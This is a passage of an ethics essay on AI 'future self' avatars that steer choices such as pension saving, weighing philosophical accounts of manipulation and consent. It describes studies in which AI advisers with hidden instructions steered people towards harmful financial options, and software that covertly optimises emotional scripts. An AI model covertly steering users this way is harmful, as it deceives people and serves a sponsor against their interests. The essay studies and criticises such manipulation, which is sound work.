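The content was also one-sided, because every character was happy with a choice that had turned out well. Science News reports that the team left out bad futures because research links imagining them to distress. That is a fair reason, but a participant who met only A's future self got a personal account of only A's advantages. A page of text listing the same advantages might have persuaded just as many people.

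The obvious comparison for an AI future self is a plain assistant that runs on the same language model, uses the same questionnaire and makes the same favourable case for each option, but has no face or voice and doesn't claim to have lived with the choice. The earlier studies of mood and future self-continuity included a chatbot that wasn't a future self, but the one experiment that measured decisions didn't.

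The choice of control group probably also explains why the experiments differ on future self-continuity. Albrecht and colleagues found that future selves clearly outperformed a neutral chatbot on this measure. In the life-path experiment, the control group wrote down two possible futures and then thought about them in silence. Their future self-continuity rose from 3.80 to 4.16, and the avatar groups' gains were not significantly larger. Thinking about possible futures may therefore be a fair substitute for an avatar when the aim is to help people feel closer to their future selves.

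### After the switch

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to switching while holding the others constant. Each extra point of intention to follow through afterwards was associated with about half the odds of having switched. The researchers suggest that switchers had recognised a better option but hadn't yet formed firm plans. Their weaker intentions would be natural given that they had held the new preference for only a few minutes, but equally natural if the character had talked them into something they didn't much want.

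The text discusses a tendency for people who began with a strong sense of agency to switch more often, which wasn't significant by the usual standard. A less noticed result in the same table was significant and points the other way. Among people who started with a similar sense of agency, those who switched tended to end up feeling less in charge. Each extra point of agency at the end went with about 60 per cent lower odds of having switched.

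Neither finding is solid. The model includes 34 predictors, and its reported fit implies that only about 60 people switched. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten such cases per predictor. Switching could also have caused the weak intentions and lower agency, or something else about the conversation could have caused all three.

Weak intentions matter less in a study than in a pension app. A participant who wavers for an afternoon and then goes to law school as planned has lost nothing. Ana's app places a button directly below the character, so she can commit to a monthly deduction based on a preference that might have faded within hours.

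### Did the third option widen the choice or steer it?

In the group that met three future selves, eight of 40 people chose the life that the AI had suggested. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe this as a more than sevenfold increase over the control group and as evidence that AI can expand human choice. The control group's figure is a single person, so the ratio is imprecise. A larger problem is that nobody in the control group saw a third option. According to Science News, the researchers asked them only whether they would choose a path they hadn't previously considered. The increase could therefore come from offering people a specific option, whether or not a simulated future self presents it.

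The comparison therefore shows that people sometimes accept a concrete suggestion, but it doesn't show that the avatar helped. The researchers could have shown the control group the new option as one line of text. If a fifth of that group had chosen it too, the simulated life would have had no effect on how many people chose it.

There is still a good case that the suggestion widened people's choices. It drew on the goals and values they had written down, it kept their two original options, and 32 of the 40 turned it down. People stuck between two alternatives often fail to notice a third, and they would thank a human mentor who pointed one out. People without such a mentor have more to gain from a machine that does the same.

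But there are many possible third options, and the AI chose which one to simulate. Van Baal points out that companies can attract customers to inferior products because they are shiny and new, and says the study doesn't settle whether the AI adds anything of value. The design may also have given this option an unfair advantage. The bioengineering professor in the paper's example appears to combine the attractions of medicine and engineering. The character already has the job, and the difficulty of becoming a professor doesn't come up unless the user asks.

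A language model's biases could shape the suggestion too. Science News describes preliminary research in which a chatbot encouraged hypothetical people on higher incomes to dream big, and advised those on lower incomes to take fewer risks and look for stability. If the life-path system has a similar bias, it might suggest a professorship to a richer user and a safe office job to a poorer one with the same talents, and each would see the suggestion as a new possibility.

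The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different objection, which also applies to the original two options. She argues that in a truly hard choice neither option is better overall, so more information can't reveal the right answer, and the person has to decide what kind of life to commit to. If so, someone who drops both options for a more exciting third may have avoided that decision. Chang is building her own AI tool, with exercises that take hours and include ways each option might go well or badly. Users sometimes conclude that they aren't ready to choose.

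Researchers could separate widening from steering by varying what the third character recommends. Some participants would meet a future self whose life closely fits their stated values, and others would meet one whose life fits them poorly but makes an equally good story. If people mostly accepted the good match and rejected the bad one, the system would be helping them find something they wanted. If about a fifth of each group accepted the recommendation, they would be responding to the presentation, and whoever picked the third option would be choosing for them. In Ana's case, the provider would pick it, and could recommend either paying off her credit card before she saves more or investing in its most expensive fund.

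## What makes an influence manipulative

The same aged face and cloned voice could be used to advise Ana to pay off her credit card or to buy her provider's most expensive fund. Most people would call the second manipulation but hesitate to say the same of the first, so the technique alone doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) reviews several decades of proposed definitions and reports objections to nearly all of them.

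The regretful version of Ana's session is a useful case to try them on. In it, her older self blames her rented flat, her solitary life and her bad hip on staying at 5 per cent.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as the tendency to think an event likely because it is easy to picture. If someone openly tries to change Ana's mind, she can take that into account, ask who is behind the attempt, and discount what they tell her. When the attempt is hidden, she acts on somebody else's reasons while believing they are her own.

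The influence in Ana's session is partly hidden. She knows that software made the woman on the screen, and she can guess that a pension provider would like her to save. She doesn't know that the provider told the model to play an Ana with regrets, or that it could have offered a balanced presentation. She doesn't need to understand the psychology of cloned voices for the influence to count as open. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet understands roughly who put it there and why, and that seems to be enough. Ana's rough understanding is wrong, because she thinks the story follows from her answers. On this account, the provider manipulates her, and telling her about the script would do much to end the manipulation.

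Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is often in plain view. One of his examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Another is an expert in online marketing who is about to turn 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them, but they still make her wonder whether she should have children after all. Similarly, the people who preferred a brand with their own face on its billboard did so even though the editing was obvious.

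A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that the father doesn't manipulate his daughter. If she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, he coerced her. This reply preserves the definition, but it would let Ana's provider clear itself of manipulation by announcing the guilt trip in advance.

Klenk also objects that this account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If two customers get the same session and only one works out how the provider wrote it, an account that requires influence to stay hidden implies that the provider manipulated only the other customer, though it treated both alike. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the companies. Counting failed attempts to hide influence as well as successful ones would solve this problem, but not the problem of the father.

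### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation in a way that covers open guilt trips too. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, a person attends to beliefs that are true and relevant, wants most what she thinks she has most reason to do, and feels emotions that suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

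The relevant ideal is the influencer's own idea of what is right for Ana. Noggle models this on lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement. Suppose two managers each order the regretful script for Ana. One knows that a larger pension would not have spared the woman the rented flat or the bad hip, and wants Ana to feel more regret than the facts justify. The other honestly believes that saving too little ruins old age, and thinks a 30-year-old saving 5 per cent ought to be afraid. On Noggle's account, the first manager manipulates Ana and the second doesn't, though the second may be to blame for not checking the figures. Noggle accepts this consequence even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, and condemns him for racism but not for manipulation.

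When a company influences someone, it is hard to say whose beliefs determine whether the influence is manipulative. A manager approves the campaign, someone else writes the prompt, and a language model generates the detail about the hip. Noggle thinks outsiders can so rarely know a manipulator's intentions that society should encourage manipulators to feel guilty rather than punish them, but Ana could hardly rely on their guilt to protect her.

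Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. An AI future self that looked hurt when Ana hesitated would put the same kind of pressure on her. The Mexican pension fund's limited-time offer was a milder form of it.

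### Not caring whether the reasons are good

Klenk instead argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reason to. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he adds that trickery accounts like Noggle's treat a side effect as the aim, because manipulators rarely want faulty beliefs or emotions for their own sake. Klenk's account fits businesses well. Nobody at Ana's provider needs to want her to feel groundless regret, since they only need to test several scripts and keep the one that raises contributions most.

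To apply the definition, one can ask whether the provider would have chosen the script even if it had shown Ana no reason to save. If a video of kittens would have replaced it as soon as kittens worked better, the influence was careless. (Discussing notifications from a meditation app, Klenk attaches the charge of manipulation to the answer "no", but his definition requires "yes".)

On Klenk's definition, a well-meaning provider can still manipulate Ana. It may care a great deal that she has reason to save and still choose its script purely for effect, as Klenk says some parents do with small children. His definition therefore covers a lot of ordinary selling and child-rearing. He thinks influence of this kind is often permissible, so calling the session manipulative in his sense leaves open whether it wrongs Ana.

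A manipulator can use good advice. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and, until then, gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. This person has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks they were manipulating you all along, even though you had good reasons for everything you did on their advice.

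Ana's provider could likewise give her an honest session this year so that she trusts her simulated future self's praise for an expensive fund next year. Noggle could count this as trickery, since the provider wants Ana to believe, falsely, that it is trustworthy. He would have more trouble calling it trickery if the provider had no further plan and told the truth only because its tests showed that truth sells. That provider would still fit Gorin's description of manipulators, who care about what a reason will make people do and not about whether it is a good reason. Ana seems to have little to complain about, as she got accurate figures and used them. But given the provider's motive, she can expect it to exaggerate if exaggeration ever starts to sell better.

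### What autonomy asks of Ana

An attempt to manipulate Ana can fail and leave her as much in charge of her life as before. Whether a successful attempt damages her autonomy depends on what autonomy requires.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Gerald Dworkin built a similar idea into his theory of autonomy, set out most fully in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). In that theory, autonomous people can reflect on their desires and either accept them or try to change them. Ana endorses her wish to save on reflection if she wants to be moved by it. She does, because she has meant to save more for years, and she probably still would after the regretful session.

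That seems too easy, because the app may have shaped her answer. If the simulated Ana had falsely persuaded her that she had already decided to save before opening the app, the app would have partly caused her endorsement. Dworkin saw this problem and required that the reflection itself be free of influences such as deception and manipulation. But then his account needs a definition of manipulation before it can explain how manipulation harms autonomy.

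John Christman instead judges a desire by how it came about. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he holds that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided she was thinking clearly and not deceiving herself. Ana could apply this test by watching a recording of the meeting where her provider chose the regretful script over the balanced one. She might not mind, just as people don't mind learning that a charity tested several versions of its appeal. If she felt used, and would have resisted had she known, her new desire to save would fail the test, however sensible the saving. Her desire could also pass the test if she thought the session was fair, even if she wished she worried less about money.

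Sarah Buss doubts that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that victims of manipulation still make their own choices, and that people willingly accept plenty of it in courtship. Ana presses the button herself, but if she does so believing that £75 a month will buy a flat by the sea, she is less able to get what she wants and so, in any ordinary sense, has less control over her life.

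Manipulation can even protect an autonomous decision. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have acted rightly overall, but an honest way of doing so would have been better. The same could be true of an app that frightens Ana into keeping a resolution she made when she was calm.

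### Can a vivid picture repair judgement?

The best defence of the AI future self is that Ana's judgement was faulty before she opened the app. Like most people, she gives too little weight to a distant self she can barely imagine. A vivid picture of that self may correct this, and if it does, it improves her reasoning rather than bypassing it.

Philosophers who write about manipulation accept that a vivid appeal can be non-manipulative. According to Noggle, describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the speaker is trying to get the listener to give the children's suffering its proper weight. The encyclopedia notes that graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving don't seem obviously manipulative, even when they teach people nothing new.

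Gorin goes further and describes a severely depressed patient whose illness makes it hard for her to choose what she herself judges best. Her doctor words the options to steer her towards that choice, so the wording replaces the reasoning she can't manage. Gorin calls this manipulation but doesn't think it wrong, because the patient isn't responding properly to reasons and the choice is a good one from her own point of view. If Ana has meant for years to save and keeps failing because being 67 feels unreal to her, she somewhat resembles that patient.

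A defender might add that the provider has to show Ana something, and that a plain page of figures also influences her decision, in favour of spending. The encyclopedia answers this kind of argument with the example of a packed train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

The more serious reply is that we can't measure whether a simulated future self is accurate or gives a risk the right emphasis. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle holds that drawing attention to a fact is manipulative if it makes the fact seem more important to the decision than it is. So correcting someone's judgment this way requires an accurate picture and proportionate emphasis. The starving children exist, and doctors know roughly how often smoking causes lung disease, but nobody can compare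 the simulated Ana with the real Ana at 67, or work out how much attention Ana should give to a bad hip she may never have.

The discounting formula shows why proportion matters. Suppose Ana's *k* is 0.10 on an ordinary payday but 0.06 when she thinks calmly about her whole life. Her extra £75 would grow to £224 by age 67, but even at 0.06 that is worth only £70 to her now, so she would rather spend the £75. A session that lowers her *k* to 0.04 gets her to save, but it reduces her impatience further than she would choose for herself. The provider sees that she pressed the button, as it would if the session had corrected her impatience properly.

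A defender can try to supply the missing measures. The app could ask Ana how much she wants to save before she meets any simulated future self, and encourage her only up to that amount. It could also use records of real pensioners, so that if a third of those with similar savings rent their homes, she rents in a third of the futures she sees. The picture doesn't have to be perfect, since Ana now has no picture of her future at all, and that doesn't give her an accurate view either.

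These changes would make the session much easier to defend, but they would also reduce the role of the invented life. Records can support a claim about a third of pensioners, but not a detail like "I never got to the sea", and such details probably supply much of the emotional force. Better reasoning doesn't protect Ana from her sponsor either. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this brings its own danger, because a designer can use their good reasoning to serve the designer's ends.

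Neither side of this exchange can say how much a person of 30 should care about being 67. If Parfit was right that caring somewhat less needn't be irrational, there may be no single correct amount, and Ana's own considered view is the only standard left. An app can ask her for that view, but it can also change it if it is persuasive. The repair defence justifies a reminder that goes only as far as Ana asked, but not a life story written to move her as far as possible. The trials so far don't help much, because they measured whether people became more patient, not how patient they wanted to be.

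### When nobody meant to manipulate

Suppose nobody at the provider wrote the regretful script. Instead, the company told its software to try thousands of openings and keep whichever raised contributions most, and the software kept the one that mentions the bad hip. On Noggle's account, there is no manipulator, because nobody tried to lead Ana astray. That is hard to accept, since her session is word for word the same as it was when a person wrote the script.

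*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separates four elements of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them helps it achieve its objective. A causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what, can reveal such an incentive. If the software's objective is to raise contributions, the arrows run from its choice of script to Ana's beliefs and feelings, then to whether she presses the button, then to the software's score. Changing Ana's mind is a means to a higher score, so the incentive exists. If the score depends only on how well the script matches the provider's figures, no path to the score runs through Ana, and the incentive disappears. Cloning a voice is cheap, and Carroll and colleagues add that systems that can influence people cheaply will often have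 such incentives.

A system can have intent without humanlike thought. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition in which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. This separates systematic patterns from accidents. When the Future You chatbot told a reporter that his mother had died, upsetting him presumably served no objective, so the remark was an accident. Software that keeps mentioning the bad hip because doing so influences customers is closer to having a plan. The provider could test this by rewarding the software for accuracy alone. If the hip then disappeared from the scripts, the software had been using it for its effect on customers.

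*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also warns that covertness is a good but imperfect sign of manipulation, since guilt trips can be manipulative even when they are open. The definition that Carroll and colleagues propose doesn't require harm. They call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The provider's software meets this definition as long as customers don't know how it chose the script.

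Calling the software manipulative shouldn't excuse the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aims to get another person to do what they want and is reckless about how. A company that demands higher pension contributions and never reads what its software tells customers meets both conditions. Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulating them, because most machines couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. Today's models can explain the reasons for and against a pension contribution quite well, so the carelessness now lies mainly in the goals that companies give them.

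Researchers have begun to measure manipulation by AI models. Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), gave 233 people an AI adviser for financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had hidden instructions to steer the user. In the financial tasks, about 60 per cent of people with these advisers moved towards harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those with a neutral adviser. Giving the steering adviser psychological tactics made no further difference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday requests for advice.

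The largest of these projects, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), consists of nine experiments with 10,101 people, conducted under Google DeepMind's ethics board. The researchers count how often a model uses manipulative cues, and separately measure how much people change their beliefs or behaviour compared with people who only read information cards. It makes sense to measure these separately, because a guilt trip doesn't always work and people can also be persuaded by honest arguments.

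Even together, the two measures miss some of what worries philosophers. A count of cues might miss Gorin's manipulator, who uses sound arguments, and a measure of changed minds could wrongly flag a good teacher. For AI future selves, researchers could add the expensive-fund test and check whether the character becomes less persuasive when its advice gets worse.

### Where the accounts agree and where they split

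The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who thinks that manipulation has no exact definition, only features that make an influence more or less typical of it. One can list such features for AI future selves without settling the theory. On most accounts, an AI future self is manipulative if:

- the sponsor knows that the story exaggerates how much the choice would change
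- the sponsor lets the user think that her own answers produced a recommendation it had scripted
- the character tells her false things about her own past, such as that she had already decided
- the sponsor invents a deadline so that she acts before she has thought.

The accounts split over:

- an emotional appeal that the sponsor fully discloses, which isn't manipulation if manipulation must be hidden, but can be on Noggle's and Klenk's accounts
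- an exaggerated story that the sponsor sincerely believes, which Noggle doesn't count
- accurate reasons that the sponsor gives only because they sell, which Gorin and Klenk count and Noggle doesn't
- a vivid but proportionate picture that helps the user towards a goal she already had, which Noggle would call counsel and Klenk would call manipulation if the sponsor chose it only for its effect
- a script that software found by trial and error, which Carroll and colleagues can count if it works covertly, and Noggle can't.

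## Consent as the test of legitimate influence

Philosophers who disagree about whether the regretful script manipulates Ana might still agree that it would be harmless if she had asked for it. Under the consent test, an influence is legitimate if the person validly agreed to it. Consent makes surgery and boxing permissible, while cutting or hitting someone without it is assault. Consent can presumably also make it legitimate to tell someone a sad story about a pension.

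Agreement counts as consent only if it meets certain conditions, which medical ethicists have worked out in the most detail. The person must have the information that matters to the decision and understand it. She must agree voluntarily, without threats or undue pressure. She must also be competent, that is, able to weigh the decision at the time, so a small child or someone very drunk can't validly consent to much. Ana is a sober adult who can close the app, so her case mostly depends on what she knew and understood.

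### Four things to agree to

When Ana takes her selfie, she could be agreeing to any of four things:

- the use of her face, voice and answers to build the character
- the technique, in which an invented older Ana speaks to her as "I"
- the goal of saving more
- the sponsor's interest, meaning that the provider chose the recommendation and earns a fee on whatever she adds.

A user might accept one part of a future-self simulation and refuse the others. Plenty of people would upload a selfie for fun but not want to hear about pensions, and someone keen to save might hate hearing the case for it in her own voice.

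In practice, permission to use the data is often treated as covering all four. In the trust game, researchers cloned participants' voices from the recordings of their consent, then used the clones on them without telling them. Experimenters often withhold such details, but a pension provider could do the same with the paragraph Ana reads aloud, and it would have her signed permission for the recording.

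The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose a stricter rule for "digital duplicates", partly autonomous digital copies of real people. The person copied must know who is copying them and why. They may try the duplicate before anyone else does, veto it, and withdraw later, and they must consent again to any new form or use. Danaher and Nyholm add four further conditions: the duplicate does at least some good, people who deal with it know what it is, someone takes reasonable steps against harm, and the situation doesn't require the real person. A duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible in their view, though it may still be a bad idea.

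Danaher and Nyholm's consent rule mainly protects people from what others might do with their likeness, such as an employer who fires a worker and keeps the copy. Ana, however, is both the person copied and the audience. Her provider could truthfully tell her that it is copying her to help her plan for retirement, without mentioning the script or the fee. Danaher and Nyholm also rule out duplicates that people use to manipulate others, but applying that to Ana requires a definition of manipulation, and the consent test was supposed to make such a definition unnecessary.

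Nyholm also co-wrote an international consensus paper that gives consent a smaller role, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*. According to the preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), the paper came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore. Its framework starts from harm and proportionality, then adds four supporting values whose weight varies with the setting: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Ana's signature would cover only information permission, so on this view it does little to settle whether the simulation's influence is legitimate.

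Albrecht and colleagues want designers to separate reflection from persuasion, which would help users distinguish the technique from the goal. They describe this as preserving users' "sense that their imagined future emerges from authentic self-reflection". A provider could preserve that sense by hiding its script well, but Ana's consent depends on whether the future she imagines actually comes from her own reflection.

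Some evidence suggests that people can accept a goal but reject the technique used to promote it. In *Digital future-self interventions to promote physical activity*, Penfornis, Nooren and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups with ten people in the Netherlands, aged 47 to 70, who did little exercise. They showed the groups two prototypes. In one, a virtual coach asked users to imagine an active and an inactive future self. In the other, an avatar of the user became slimmer, happier and more agile as the user exercised. Six of the ten disliked the avatar because it dwelt on body size, and three felt under pressure to be slim, which they considered unattainable and unimportant. Only two expected the avatar to motivate them, although seven liked seeing it become happier. People who had signed up only to become more active would also have received a message about their weight.

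The groups met in February 2022 and only looked at prototypes, so their responses don't show how many people would accept a talking AI future self. But two participants made comments that bear on consent. Ben (a pseudonym) had no objection to an AI coach because he "would have been the one who decided to do this". Jessica thought a lookalike avatar would motivate her if she truly stood behind making one.

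### Tied to the mast

Consent makes the most difference when people arrange pressure on themselves. Suppose a smoker who has failed to quit three times sets up an AI future self with a bad cough. He tells it to appear at nine each evening, when he usually gives in, and not to be nice. Its messages are one-sided and play on his fear. If his sister had set this up in secret, he would have good reason to be furious. But because he chose the pressure himself, it doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

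The classic case of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster studies the practice in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, he explains that people bind themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and inconsistency over time. They remove an option, make it costlier or slower to obtain, or avoid learning that it exists. *Ulysses Unbound* groups the smoker who wants to quit with the person who thinks he ought to save for his old age, because both are prone to procrastinate.

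The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the law gives such people little help. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he notes that an American can't check into a "fat farm" and give the staff legal power to keep him there until he loses weight. The recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling imagined legal remedies, including a permanent warrant for the police to search a smoker's home for tobacco, but wasn't sure a wise society would allow them. Tom's app provides some of the same help in a much gentler form, since it can only nag him.

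*Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) suggests that people use nudges on themselves. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any. A self-nudge might be keeping pills beside the toothbrush or a phone in the glove compartment. People can only do this if they know what in their surroundings affects their behaviour and how to change it. Researchers who nudge others rarely share that knowledge. Reijula and Hertwig checked 12 articles on nudging people towards fruit and vegetables by moving food around, and in none of them did researchers tell participants what they had changed or why it should work. Tom knows both. In the *Odyssey*, Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens and tells him how to resist them, and he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. A pension provider could take Circe's role by explaining why people neglect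 their later years and offering Ana a tool that she sets up herself.

Some people seem to want this kind of pressure. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six prospective users about chatbots that imitate the user. One prospective user wanted the chatbot to "hold me accountable". Another pictured a friend who would be "nudging you into that right direction".

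Self-binding, however, justifies Tom's app much better than Ana's, because Tom chose the goal, the hour and the tone, while Ana chose only to take a selfie. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions, and adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. Seip's remark applies without qualification to a pension provider that writes the script for a customer's older self, since the provider is trying to bind the customer.

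### Agreeing before you know what it is like

Schelling imagines a patient who agrees to an operation that anaesthetic can't make painless, then begs the surgeon to stop. The patient consented before he could know what such pain was like. A conversation is much milder, but the reporter had agreed only to a chat when his simulated future self told him that his mother had died.

People consent to many things without knowing how they will feel, including psychotherapy and having children. Patients can consent to treatment without foreseeing the pain because doctors explain what effects to expect and how likely each one is. A provider could do the same for Ana if the longer-term effects of talking to an AI future self were known, but researchers have mostly measured effects minutes after the conversation. Nobody can tell Ana how she is likely to feel next month about a decision she makes tonight.

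A right to stop also protects less well against persuasion than against pain. The patient on the table knows that something is wrong, but if the character has persuaded Ana, she simply feels convinced, and the character has changed the judgement she would need to object. Danaher and Nyholm's right to a preview would help, especially if Ana could read the character's opening lines as plain text before hearing them in her own voice.

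Shirvani and colleagues see a related danger in chatbots that imitate the user, because people may treat the answers as special knowledge of who they really are. They recommend telling users at the start that the character is artificial, then letting the conversation feel natural, and reminding them when they ask for a high-stakes recommendation. The people they interviewed were responding to descriptions and scenarios, so this is informed speculation. Still, immersion works partly by letting users forget what they agreed to, and a message just above the contribution button would remind Ana of it when she needs it.

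### Agreement that wears off

In the Dutch student trial, daily use of the app dropped steeply within three weeks. People who stop opening an app have clearly withdrawn, but it is harder to tell whether those who continue still agree or have just formed a habit. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, randomly assigned 180 people to a generic counsellor chatbot or to one of two versions of a future self that copied their conversational style. The future selves produced more emotional and cognitive engagement. That helps if the problem is people dropping out, but it also means that continued use could reflect attachment as much as consent. One of the professionals in the 2026 interviews compared the risk to social media addiction.

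Another professional asked whether such a chatbot would carry on "as if it's day one" while the client changed. Ana might sign up while single, then two years later have a baby and nursery fees to pay. A character built from her old questionnaire would still urge her to save for a seaside flat.

For Ana, the remedy is to ask for her consent again from time to time and let her leave whenever she likes. That remedy could ruin Tom's plan, because he will want to switch the character off at nine in the evening. Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling observes that people usually side with the self who asked for their help, but he distrusts his own confidence on this point because he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay there "goes unrepresented". The later self may also know something new.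 In one of Schelling's examples, a man who has sworn off tobacco learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke.

Waiting periods can help, since an impulse often passes before the wait is over. Tom could reasonably set himself a rule that he can silence the character at once, because nobody should have to listen to it, but must confirm the next morning to cancel the whole arrangement. If the provider made Ana wait a day before she could leave, it would be imposing a rule she never asked for.

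### When refusing is risky

Schelling was most impressed by the objection that powerful people would force others to volunteer for legal self-binding. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she let doctors sterilise her. He expected employers, parole boards and school admissions officers to demand similar proof of good intentions once it was available. Voluntary lie-detector tests already created this pressure, since people took a refusal as a sign of something to hide.

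People could easily feel pressure to agree to meet an AI future self. A man on probation, like most of those in the Dutch offender study, might worry about how it would look if he declined. So might a shop assistant whose employer includes the exercise in her first week. A patient may not want to disappoint the doctor who recommends it. In the sunscreen trial, Brazilian pupils saw their aged faces during a lesson, in front of their classmates, where a teenager might find it awkward to object. Children's competence to consent is a further problem. One professional thought younger users might find a copy of themselves "uncanny or bizarre", and Shirvani and colleagues suggest that young people may need limits on session length and a human to take over.

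Excluding everyone who is under someone else's authority would be a mistake, because some of them have more to gain from thinking ahead than the university students who fill most trials. Prisoners can validly consent to dental treatment, so constraint doesn't invalidate every agreement. Consent depends on whether people can refuse without anything bad happening to them. Someone independent could make the offer without telling the probation officer or manager who declined, and those who decline could get an hour with a human adviser instead. Children should agree for themselves in addition to having a parent's permission, though a parent who badly wants a doctor in the family also has an interest in the outcome, as a sponsor does. If an employer both runs the simulation and decides on promotions, the offer is no longer independent, and consent carries little weight however carefully the form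 is worded.

### An older self who cannot sign

Schelling's rival selves, the Tom who wants to quit and the Tom who wants a cigarette, are both real. They take turns in the same body, and each can complain about the other. Ana at 67 doesn't exist yet, and the AI character playing her isn't her, so when it tells Ana that it is glad she saved more, its statement isn't anyone's approval.

Even real gratitude would be weaker evidence than it seems. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby-Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. He at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards, but then realised that a survivor's thanks don't show the sailors were right, since the survivor is no longer the one in pain. A comfortable Ana of 67 would likewise be thanking her younger self for sacrifices she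 no longer has to make.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar mistake, "simulation without participation". In its example, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient named Diego and then treats Diego himself. If the model shows Diego accepting a plan, the staff may treat that as his own acceptance. The clinic could at least ask Diego, but nobody can ask Ana at 67.

Karpus and Strasser draw on Derek Parfit's work to suggest when a digital replica might count as a genuine extension of a person. Even if Ana's character met their standard, all its psychological connections would be to the 30-year-old who filled in the questionnaire. It would therefore be an extension of Ana at 30, with no more right than she has to speak for her older self.

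One could reply that the character doesn't need to consent to anything, because Ana, at 30, has to decide for her older self anyway and will decide better if someone argues her older self's side. Schelling briefly considers a similar arrangement, in which two selves who never exist at the same time each hire a lawyer to bargain for them. This is an attractive model for an AI future self, but a lawyer owes loyalty to the client, and the AI takes instructions from a company that earns a fee on the outcome. The 30-year-old Ana, who might want a deposit for a flat, has no lawyer. One of the professionals Shirvani and colleagues interviewed thought the central ethical question was "who the chatbot serves".

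Like a lawyer pleading for a client, the character may argue for Ana's future self but has no right to give Ana orders. It could fairly tell her that she may need more at 67 than 5 per cent will bring. It shouldn't tell her "I need you to press the button", because no actual person has that need.

### What the provider would have to ask Ana

A consent rule for the pension app would put four separate questions to Ana, with "no" as the starting answer to each.

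| Ana's decision | What she learns first | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her face, voice and answers | What the provider keeps, and for how long | She gets a narrator or plain text |
| The technique | That the life story is invented, with a sample to read | She gets a table of figures |
| The goal | That she sets the target and the character won't argue for more | The character answers questions but recommends nothing |
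| The sponsor's interest | Who wrote the recommendation, and what the provider earns from it | She gets a link to free independent guidance |

The provider should answer the last question with a sum of money. Ana would probably have an extra £60,000 at 67, and a hypothetical annual fee of 0.5 per cent would earn the provider about £300 from it that year.

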